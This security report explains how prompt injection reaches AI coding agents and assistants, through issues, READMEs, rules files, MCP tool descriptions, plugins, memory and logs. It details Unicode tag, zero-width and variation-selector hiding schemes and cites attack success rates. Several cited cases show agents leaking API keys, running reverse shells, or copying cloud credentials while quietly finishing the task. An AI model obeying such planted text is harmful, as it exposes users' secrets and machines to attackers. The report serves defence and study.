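# Prompt injection against AI agents: how attacks enter, how data leaves, and how to measure total exposure

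## What is prompt injection, and why can an agent not simply ignore it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. The attacker writes something that reads like an instruction and gets it into the model's input, and the model acts on it as though it came from someone entitled to give orders. Security researchers call the attacker's text the payload. Against a chatbot, the result is often just a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages or browse the web, so a successful attack can send a private document to a stranger or start a program on the user's machine.

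### One bug report, step by step

Suppose a programmer maintains open-source software on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Anyone with an account can file an "issue", a public note that reports a bug. Somebody files one about a login failure, and the programmer asks a coding agent to look at the newest issue and fix it.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next as a loop of six steps. The software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive on this pass. At the start, the context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the programmer's request. Some agents fetch background documents at this point, and many have the model write out some reasoning. The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and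 its settings, in this case a tool that fetches an issue. Ordinary software around the model, rather than the model itself, carries out the call and fetches the text of the issue from GitHub. That software then adds the text to the context and runs the model again on the entire context to get the next tool call.

The tool result contains the text of the issue, all of it written by the outsider who filed it. The outsider might describe the login failure and then add a paragraph asking the agent to search a private repository and paste what it finds into the proposed fix. That paragraph is now in the context along with the programmer's request, and the model's next tool call depends on both. If the model chooses the action the outsider requested, the software carries it out with the programmer's credentials, just as it carried out the first call.

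Researchers demonstrated almost this attack in 2025 against GitHub's official server for MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that this server alone could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private data out. According to Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, the attack worked partly because the access token covered every repository the programmer had authorised, with no confirmation for individual files, and partly because the payload presented the file reading as part of fixing the bug. The programmer never saw a request for approval. A token limited to the one public repository would have given the agent no access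 to private data, though the agent would still have followed the attacker's instructions.

### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

An agent's software keeps track of which text came from the programmer and which came from GitHub, but it passes all of it to the language model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. The software uses special markers called role tags to show where a system prompt, user message or tool output begins. Wang and colleagues note that conventional programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, whereas an agent's role tags are more tokens in the same sequence. Developers train models to give text under a system or user tag more authority than text under a tool tag. This training has an effect, but it produces a learned tendency, and nothing in the machinery stops text under a tool tag from influencing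 the next action. That text has to be able to influence the agent's actions, or the agent could not use the GitHub issue at all.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak that tendency can be in four open models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a small classifier to identify the surrounding tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then applied it to real chat users' messages wrapped in tool tags. If the models relied on tags to identify the speaker, the classifier should have labelled those messages as tool output. Instead, it scored them at 76 to 88% as user text, depending on the model, and never above 20% as tool output. These models apparently identify who is speaking mostly from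 how the text sounds.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a file while it summarised a web page. The success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most.

These findings have two limits. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Agents also ignore many injections. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, standard planted commands worked in 0 to 2% of 100 attacks on every model except one small open model, where they worked in 26%. The researchers attribute the low rates to models having memorized what familiar attacks look like, which means a new phrasing can get past them. If so, a low failure rate against known attacks is weak evidence of how a model will handle a new one.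 This problem comes up again in measuring attack success rates.

Web developers have a fix for a similar confusion, which attackers exploit through SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a careless website might build a query by pasting whatever a visitor types as a username into the middle of a command. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then a command, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the rest. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database never interprets the username as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

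Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for the same thing in language models, an interface with one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields, but the attack still worked through the data field. Separate fields do little good when the model treats the contents of both in the same way. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

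In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. A database engine executes instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, so a defence can keep the two separate. Inside a model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so the model processes instructions and data in the same way. Developers can train it to rank instructions above data, or highlight the data for it, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

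The word "may" is needed because nobody has proved that a language model could not have such a boundary, and Ye and colleagues treat how to train one in as an open question. The claim concerns models as companies now build them, and it has held up fairly well. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). Almost a year later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) still reported that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

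An agent forbidden to follow any instruction it finds in a tool result could not do a lot of useful work. The issue may list the steps that reproduce the bug, and the repository may hold a file that tells contributors which tests to run. The programmer wants the agent to act on both. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and they found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress the context, then fail when a task needs it. A request to run the tests before submitting has the same grammar as a request to read the credentials file before submitting, and both reach the agent by the same route. They differ in whether the programmer would approve, which the agent cannot determine from the text of the issue.

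### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the attack. The bug report is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the payload in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. In David C's example, a job applicant who never touches the recruiter's software hides a line in a CV telling the software to approve it. The user in an indirect attack is usually a victim who has done nothing unusual. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 dealt with direct injection and 20 with indirect, and indirect injection dominated the work on agents.

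Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for a weapon. Prompt injection, in Willison's sense, depends on mixing trusted and untrusted text in one context. Willison objects to the confusion because he says developers who take injection to mean jailbreaking assume it can only embarrass the model vendor and ignore it. An attacker can still combine the two by planting a jailbreak in a web page for someone else's agent to read.

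The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, calling it a "prompt-injection attack"; Willison (2025) credits the tweet with coining the term. In September Riley Goodside posted examples in which the model followed a sentence inside a text instead of translating the text as it had been told to, and Willison proposed the same name and popularised it. Within days people were hijacking a recruitment startup's Twitter bot for fun. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave indirect injection its name in February 2023. By October 2024 an agent could operate a desktop computer, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page with a one-line request could get Anthropic's Claude Computer Use demo to download and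 launch a program, as Willison (2024) reported. Maloyan and Namiot also date to 2024 the arrival of coding assistants that run shell commands, edit files and browse the web on their own.

Greshake and colleagues anticipated much of this in attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and their own mock applications, which had email, an address book and a memory. For Bing Chat, they put payloads in web page comments that browsers don't display, and the chatbot's sidebar read them. Bing Chat accepted text from a web page that it had blocked when a user typed it. The mock email assistant forwarded its payload to the user's contacts, spreading it like a worm, and a payload saved in memory took effect again in a later session. The Copilot attack was much less reliable and lost most of its effect in larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that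 indirect injection was possible, but they reported no success rates, and their mock applications handled only prepared material.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The general problem, a program tricked into misusing its own authority, is older than language models. Such a program is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could choose the file where it wrote debugging output. The compiler also kept the billing records, so the operating system let it write to the billing file, which customers could not access. A customer who named the billing file as the debugging file could make the compiler overwrite it. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that nothing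 blocked this because the system checked whether the compiler had the right to write to that file, and it did.

The coding agent is in the compiler's position. GitHub checks whether the programmer's token may open the private repository, and it may, so no permission check fails. Hardy's subtitle points to a remedy called capabilities, which are permissions that travel with each request. With them, the compiler would have opened the debugging file on the customer's authority instead of its own. Capabilities work when a program can tell whose request it is serving. But an agent generates each tool call from its whole context, and an ordinary agent keeps no record of whether the programmer's sentence or the stranger's caused the call. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's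 tools. Rehberger has since made the confused deputy the middle step of his AI Kill Chain, between the injection and an automatic tool call.

Willison's lethal trifecta is a simpler test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The coding agent had all three. So does an assistant that can read and send email, since the inbox is private and anybody can write to it. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Slack, in which researchers had found this kind of leak. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks, usually by blocking the route the data took out, although the models still followed planted instructions.

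The trifecta leaves out other kinds of harm, as Willison acknowledged later in 2025. An agent with no access to private data can still delete files or change code. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" widens the third condition to cover any change of state, and would let an agent work unsupervised only if it meets at most two of the three conditions. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do damage even without private data. Meta then changed the label on the two-way combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

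### What the attacker controls

The rest of this report assumes that the attacker controls only some of the text the agent reads, such as an issue, a web page, an email or a tool description. The attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request, alter the model, log in to the user's machine or intercept network traffic. Maloyan and Namiot call the weakest attacker in their scheme a content injector, who can post issues and publish pages but has no access to private repositories. Attackers at the next level can also publish tools and skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads to do a kind of job. The text in those packages falls under this assumption because the agent reads it, but malicious code in them is ordinary malware.

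The user is honest and the agent's other software works as its developers intended. The attacker can often practice on the same agent, because companies sell most of these products to anyone. For the bug report attack, the attacker might need only a free GitHub account and the patience to refine the wording.

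## How do an attacker's instructions reach an agent?

An entry channel is a route for an outsider's text into an agent's context. The GitHub issue about the login failure is one, and most agents have many more, because somebody other than the user wrote most of what an agent reads during a job. The channels differ in who can write to them, when the agent reads them and how long the text stays there. A hostile web page may affect only one session, but a line in a start-up file or in the agent's memory can take effect every time the agent runs.

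### Web pages, emails and logs

Anyone can publish a web page, but an agent reads it only if a search result, a link or the user's request leads there. The text then stays in the agent's context for the rest of the session, and the attacker can rewrite the page between visits.

Getting an agent to visit an attacker's page may not be hard, since Rehberger noticed that many agents readily follow links. In 2025 he sent OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to a page modelled on ClickFix, a trick in which criminals persuade people to copy a command from a web page and paste it into their own terminal. *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how the agent copied the commands and ran them, and the attack worked on the first try. The guidance for people who run OpenHands on their own computer is to keep it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits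 what a bad command can reach, but a sandbox doesn't stop the agent from following the page's instructions.

An attacker who knows a user's email address can put text in the inbox without having to lure anyone, and the agent reads it the next time the user asks for a summary of new messages. Shared documents work in much the same way.

Attackers can also use some channels that don't look open to outsiders, such as the log where a web application firewall records the suspicious requests it blocks from reaching a website. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack on this log called GhostJacking. The attacker, who needs no account on the system, sends a request containing instructions for an agent, and the firewall blocks the request and copies its text into the log word for word. When somebody later asks an agent to review the blocked traffic, the agent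 follows the instructions. Adversa AI, a security vendor, puts the success rate against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 90% in a configuration that the product's vendor recommends.

### Issues, pull requests and README files

On a public GitHub repository, any account holder can open an issue, comment on one or propose a change in a pull request. In the login-failure example, the programmer asked the agent to read the issue, but many projects don't require anyone to ask. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start an agent whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. The attacker then decides when the agent reads the text, and the job often has access to secret keys.

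In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks of this kind on three such agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan found the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and named the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that hackers use to direct infected machines. The attacker needs no such server here, because the stolen keys come back through GitHub itself.

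The first target was Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security faults. Guan typed the payload into the title of a pull request, and the tool posted a comment containing its own API key, the password for its account with the model provider (retold in OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*). The second target was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which copies an issue's title and body into the agent's prompt. In Guan's report, which ThreatCluster republished, the attacker opens an issue with a payload in the title and follows it with stronger payloads until the agent posts its API key publicly. Google paid a $1,337 bounty.

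Like the other two agents, GitHub's Copilot agent relied on the model's training and on warnings in the prompt. GitHub had also put three safeguards in the software around the model, and Guan got past all of them: a filter on environment variables (settings that often hold keys), a scan for secrets and a network firewall.

Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale. All three vendors confirmed and fixed the flaws, according to *Comment and Control* (2026), a secondhand summary of the disclosure. OODA Loop mentions that, by default, GitHub withholds secrets from a job when the pull request comes from a fork, an outsider's own copy of the repository. The pull request version of the attack would therefore require a project to depart from that default or an attacker to have more access than a stranger normally has, but the default doesn't cover GitHub issues.

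Attackers could still use this channel after the April fixes. In August, at the Black Hat security conference, the company Novee showed that a single issue filed by an outsider could compromise agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, under default configurations. According to Adversa AI, the attacker could run programs on the machine running the job in all three cases.

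Fewer people are in a position to attack a private repository, but they have more to gain. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects, and companies use it mostly for private work. In a case disclosed in July 2026, the attacker can open a pull request in one project but cannot see others. The attacker puts the payload in a hidden comment in the pull request's description. When a colleague asks a coding agent to review the change, the agent fetches the description through Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, follows the payload and reads other projects. The agent can do this because it acts with the colleague's permissions, as Underhill notes in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (2026), which makes this another example of the confused deputy problem.

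Microsoft had a guardrail against prompt injection, but the server's tool for returning pull request descriptions did not apply it, according to GajShield's *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review*, which summarises reporting by The Hacker News.

Fewer people can write to a README, the introductory file in a repository. An attacker must own the repository or get a change accepted. But owning one is easy, and the text then reaches everybody who downloads the project. On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an attack on people who use agents to check outside code for security faults. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes the steps. The attacker uses the README to present a script as a normal part of the project's security checks. The script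 appears to run familiar tools but also starts a malicious program. A harmless source file with a matching name makes the program look as if it was built from the project's own code.

The attack worked on Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in modes that skip user approval for any command an automatic check classes as low-risk. The check failed because the script, the program and the documentation were consistent with one another. The exposure in this case came from vetting an unfamiliar library, which is a sensible precaution but is quite likely to turn up a hostile README.

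### The "clean repository" demonstration

The AI Now repository contained a malicious program that a careful inspection might have found. The repository in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) contained no such program. Hall and Engelbrecht, who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI security, wanted to know whether an attacker with only a public repository could take over the computer of anyone who opened it with Claude Code.

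They built a repository for an invented deployment tool. Its setup notes list two ordinary steps, installing the required packages and then running an initialisation command. If someone tries to use the tool before initialising it, it stops with an error message that names the missing command. A lot of real software behaves this way.

The initialisation command starts a short setup script, which looks up a DNS record. DNS translates domain names into internet addresses, and a domain's owner can also store free text there in a TXT record. The script treats the text as a configuration value, but runs it as a command. Hall and Engelbrecht stored an encoded command in the record. Once decoded, it opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer.

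In the demonstration, a developer gives Claude Code the link and asks it to get the project running. Claude Code reads the notes and installs the packages. It tries to use the tool, gets the error and runs the command named in the message. The script fetches the record and the shell opens. The developer's terminal shows one line about the platform initialising and another about the environment being ready.

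The attacker can now do whatever the developer's user account can, including reading API keys and cloud credentials and installing a back door. The attacker can also change the payload for every future victim by editing the DNS record, without changing the repository. A link in a job advert or a tutorial would be enough to spread the attack.

The repository does not contain the final payload, but its setup script passes whatever text it finds in a stranger's DNS record to the command line. A reviewer could object to that step without knowing what the record contained, and a scanner could have a rule for it. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they say that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch it. The demonstration does show that a scan for known malicious code would find nothing, and that Claude Code ran the script without flagging a problem.

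The case is also a borderline example of prompt injection, because the attacker's text never contradicts the developer's request. It tells the agent how to do what the developer asked, and a hurried human following the same notes would have compromised the machine too. The agent makes this worse by treating the error as a routine fault and fixing it on its own, so nobody asks why a setup script needs a DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will run, including any script it starts and anything that script downloads. They give no success rate over repeated attempts, and they report neither a fix nor a response from Anthropic.

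### Files that an agent loads at start-up

Many coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in a project and load it at the start of a session, often before the user has asked for anything. AGENTS.md is a common name for this file, and editors such as Cursor have their own rules files. Developers use these files to set out a project's coding style, its test commands and the folders the agent should leave alone.

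An attacker can put instructions in a project's rules file by getting a change accepted into the project, or by publishing a ready-made rules file that other developers copy. The instructions then take effect in every session, for every colleague who downloads the project, until someone notices and deletes them. An attacker can make them harder to notice by writing them in invisible characters.

eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) summarises a study that tested 314 payloads on GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The researchers placed the payloads in rules files and covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods intruders use. An attack succeeded if the agent executed a malicious command. The highest success rate was 84%, well above what standard planted commands achieved in Ye and colleagues' tests.

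One reason may be that an agent is supposed to obey a rules file, so a developer can't simply tell it to ignore the instructions there.

### Tools, skills and plugins

An MCP server gives an agent text in tool descriptions and in the results of tool calls. The model needs the descriptions to choose between tools, and the agent usually loads them when it connects, so a payload in a description can influence the agent even if it never calls that tool. The result of a call can be text such as the pull request description in the Azure DevOps case. Whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions, but a result may contain text from anyone whose material the server passes along.

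TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* recounts Microsoft's hypothetical example of a company finance agent that connects to vendor records, email and an outside service that adds detail to invoices. The service's operator leaves the tool's visible name and summary alone but changes its full description, adding an instruction to collect data on unpaid invoices and attach it to the next call. The user sees the task finish normally. Approving a server once therefore gives limited protection, because its operator can change the description afterwards.

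Skills bring the same problem to the user's own machine, and so do plugins, which are add-on packages for an agent. The usual protection is pinning, where a plugin marketplace reviews one saved version of the code, called a commit, and the agent is meant to install exactly that commit. The marketplace records the commit's SHA, a 40-character code that the version-tracking program Git uses to identify it.

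In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a way around pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), all four agents asked git for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can create a branch whose name is the approved commit's 40-character SHA. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that if this branch is also the repository's default, git can deliver its code in place of the reviewed commit. This version of the flaw affected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, while Gemini CLI had a related fault in how it fetched commits.

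Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when the marketplace pins a newer version that contains malicious code, that code can reach people who installed the plugin long before, without any action on their part. The attacker might be the original author, who waits until the plugin is popular, or someone who has taken over an honest author's repository.

Plugin4Shell is an ordinary software flaw and involves no prompt injection. The agent's own software installs the wrong code, so an agent whose model ignored every planted instruction would be just as exposed. The fix is to check after the download that the commit is the right one. Anthropic added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. GitHub correctly replied that its own site rejects branch names that imitate a SHA, but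 Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and some of those allow such names. Google has retired Gemini CLI without a patch and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. AIR sells protection against this kind of attack, so it benefits if the flaw sounds serious, though two vendors did think it worth patching.

Plugin4Shell still counts as an entry channel because a plugin can contain instructions as well as code. An attacker who can replace the reviewed version can replace the text the agent reads, which would be an injection.

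### Stored memory

Some assistants save notes about the user and load them into later conversations. An outsider with no direct access to these notes can still add to them, because the assistant saves a note by making a tool call, and text from any other channel can trigger that call. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a mock assistant in 2023.

In September 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page or document ChatGPT read in one conversation could plant a false memory. In the macOS app, that memory made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server in every later conversation. OpenAI blocked the route the data took out of the app, but untrusted pages could still write to memory.

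A note planted in an assistant's memory can take effect well after the assistant read the page it came from. By then the page may be gone, and a user who looks through what the assistant read on the day the note takes effect will find nothing wrong. The note remains until the user opens the list of memories and deletes it.

### Does it matter where the attacker puts the text?

The cases so far show that each channel can work, but not which works best. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, comes closest to comparing them. It gave 19 language models 40 software tasks, such as fixing a bug, migrating a database or writing documentation. Each model worked in an isolated environment where it could issue one shell command per turn. The researchers wrote 56 attacks with goals such as stealing a password file or creating an administrator account, and planted them in file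 names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives.

In each try, one model did one task with one attack planted, and 26,220 tries had no added defence. A try counted as a success if a second language model read the record of the run and judged that the planted text had influenced what the agent did. On average, 19.6% of tries succeeded. By a stricter measure, which required a program to find concrete evidence such as a changed credential, the average was 15.4%.

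The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 4.6% for an image-processing job and 51.6% for a technical writing job, and close to 50% for organising files, installing a project's dependencies and one of the security tasks. Nguyen and colleagues looked at five of the worst tasks and found that in all of them the request told the agent to read certain material, and the agent had to explore before acting. They did not examine a matching group of safer tasks, which may share these features. Agents doing security work were also vulnerable. In one run, a model assigned to remove weak cryptography encountered a fake audit notice in the output of its first command, copied the user's cloud credentials into a project file and then resumed its task.

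Attack success rates also varied by model, from 3.2% to 41.9%, although runs of the model with the lowest rate often hit a spending limit and stopped early. The next lowest rate was 8.4%. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3% of the time, but the model still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would often have seen a finished task and no sign of an attack.

INFUSE records the surface through which each piece of text reached the agent, but Nguyen and colleagues do not publish a success rate for each surface, so their results don't show whether a payload works better in a configuration file or in terminal output. The benchmark also leaves out tool descriptions and stored memory, and its newest models are older than some that Khlaaf and Milanov attacked in July. The percentages come from tests with one simple agent program. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful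 attacks in Claude Code and Codex, only 102 worked again.

With no ranking by success rate to go on, the practical differences between channels are the ones below.

| Entry channel | Who can write to it | How long the text lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone | One session per visit, but the page stays up | OpenHands runs commands from a web page (2025) |
| Emails and shared documents | Anyone who can send to the user | Until someone deletes the message or file | Mock email assistant forwards its payload (2023) |
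| Logs | Anyone who can send the system a request | Until the log expires | GhostJacking (2026) |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | Any account holder on a public project; members on a private one | Until someone edits or deletes the text | Comment and Control (April 2026); Azure DevOps (July 2026) |
| README and setup files | The repository's owner and accepted contributors | In every downloaded copy | AI Now Institute and 0DIN demonstrations (2026) |
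| Start-up instruction files | The same people, and authors of files that developers copy | Every session in that project | 314 payloads against Copilot and Cursor |
| MCP tool descriptions | The server's operator | Every session while the server is connected | Microsoft's invoice illustration (2026) |
| Skills and plugins | The publisher, or whoever takes over the repository | Until removal; updates can replace the content | Plugin4Shell (September 2026), a software flaw |
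| Stored memory | The agent, acting on text from another channel | All later sessions, until the user deletes the note | ChatGPT's memory (2024) |

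## How can invisible characters carry instructions?

Unicode, the standard most software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. Some code points have no visible shape, so the screen shows nothing for them, but they stay in the file and the model receives them as tokens. An attacker can use these characters to hide instructions in a GitHub issue or a rules file, and someone who checks the text on screen before giving it to an agent won't see them.

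Invisible text weakens any safeguard that relies on a person reading the text first. An MCP client typically shows the user a tool's description for approval before passing it to the model, but the protocol doesn't require the two versions to match. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, planted payloads in eight ways, mostly in tool names, descriptions and settings, and all eight reached the text meant for the model. Four got past a keyword filter, but only the one in invisible characters was also missing from the approval view. Rashidi simulated that view by deleting invisible characters, which largely guaranteed this result, and the test didn't involve a model. The filter result is more informative because the filter first applied a standard Unicode clean-up that turns variant forms of a letter into the ordinary one,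 and the hidden text came through intact.

### The tag block

The best-known invisible characters are the 128 code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F (the "U+" marks a hexadecimal, or base 16, number). Unicode's designers created them to tag text with its language. The standard has since dropped that use, but the characters remain valid. Each character in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, has an invisible counterpart whose code is the ASCII code plus E0000. Capital "A" has the code 41, so its counterpart is U+E0041.

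To hide the word "tea", an attacker adds E0000 to each letter's code:

| Letter | ASCII code | Invisible twin |
|---|---|---|
| t | 74 | U+E0074 |
| e | 65 | U+E0065 |
| a | 61 | U+E0061 |

To decode the word, the reader subtracts hexadecimal E0000 from each code point, which leaves 74, 65 and 61, the ASCII codes for "tea". This requires no key. A hidden sentence needs one tag character for each character of ordinary text, so a page of instructions can fit after a full stop without moving the next word.

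Riley Goodside demonstrated prompt injection with invisible Unicode tag characters against ChatGPT on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. Rehberger then built ASCII Smuggler, a free tool that encodes and decodes text in these characters.

The characters also survive in many common applications. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) studies a benign use in which a teacher hides an instruction in a homework assignment, and a student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot gets back an answer containing a telltale phrase. It reports that a 256-byte hidden message survived Word, Google Docs, text exported to PDF, Gmail, Outlook and Slack, but that X removed it from posts, as did some versions of Apple Notes.

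### Other ways to hide or disguise text

Two invisible characters can encode any text if one stands for 0 and the other for 1. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) uses the zero-width space (U+200B) as 0 and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) as 1, with eight digits for each letter. Rehberger's version, described in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, uses two characters meant for mathematical notation, "invisible times" for 0 and "invisible plus" for 1. The letter "A" is 01000001 in binary, so in Rehberger's version it becomes one invisible times, one invisible plus, five more invisible times and a final invisible plus.

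Variation selectors are more compact. These 256 code points follow a character and set how it looks, such as whether a tick appears as plain text or as a coloured emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, and *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* (Butler, 2025) matches each value to one selector. The letter "h", for example, is the byte 0x68, which becomes U+E0158. A string of selectors can follow an emoji or an ordinary letter, and it usually survives copying because software is supposed to preserve selectors it doesn't recognise.

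Bidirectional controls, by contrast, are Unicode characters that set the direction in which a screen draws text, since Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. If a file contains a right-to-left control followed by the letters l, i, v, e, the screen shows "evil", but a program reading the file gets "live". Graves cites Boucher and Anderson's Trojan Source attacks, which used these controls to disguise vulnerabilities in source code. The controls seem less useful for smuggling a long payload to an agent, because the letters stay on the screen, although in the wrong order.

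White text, tiny fonts and HTML comments hide ordinary characters. *When Skills Lie* (2026) examines HTML comments in skill instruction files. A person viewing the formatted page doesn't see these comments, but an agent receives them in the raw file. The Azure DevOps attack also used a hidden HTML comment. Anyone who opens the raw text can read payloads hidden in these ways, and a keyword filter can search them. Tag characters usually stay invisible even in the raw text, so a reviewer needs a tool that looks for them.

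### Why some models can read hidden text

A tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens, often has no single token for a rare character and breaks it into bytes instead. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, the invisible "e" takes four bytes, F3 A0 81 A5. The invisible "f" ends in A6, the invisible "g" in A7, and so on through the lower-case alphabet. This pattern is a simple substitution cipher, which a model can apparently learn without deliberate training.

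A model may receive the tokens and still fail to decode them. Rehberger found that SWE-1, a model made by the coding-agent company Windsurf, seemed to detect tag characters but could not interpret them. Aiersilan and colleagues found the same with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but its successor, Qwen3, followed hidden instructions every time. This vulnerability can grow as models improve, because the ability to follow difficult requests also helps a model decode hidden text.

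Other models never receive the characters, because the company running the model removes them first. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that OpenAI does this for GPT-5. They also report that the tokenizer in Meta's Llama models drops tag characters, but this is doubtful. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer preserves variation selectors, usually as three tokens each, and most of these characters are close to the tag block in Unicode. Llama may have received the tag characters but failed to read the message.

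Models have more trouble with variation selectors. Butler found that models generally didn't try to decode them unaided, though Gemini 2 Flash did it in seven seconds when it could run code. Selectors can also affect a model without encoding a message. Gao and colleagues added 800 to 1,200 of them to each of 50 harmful questions and used an automated search to find sequences that made four open models answer. The search succeeded on 80% of the questions for Llama 3.1 and 98 to 100% for the other three. It relied on the model's next-token probabilities, which an attacker can read from an open model but not usually from a commercial agent.

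### How often do models obey?

Graves asked five models 30 trivia questions. A hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer followed the first word of the question. Some runs gave the model a tool for running Python code, and some put hints about the encoding in the system prompt. A try counted as a success if the reply contained that wrong answer and not the correct one. The rates below come from 8,308 graded replies, including replies to control questions with nothing hidden. The first two columns of figures combine both encodings, and the last two combine runs with and without the tool.

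| Model | No code tool | Code tool | Zero-width digits | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

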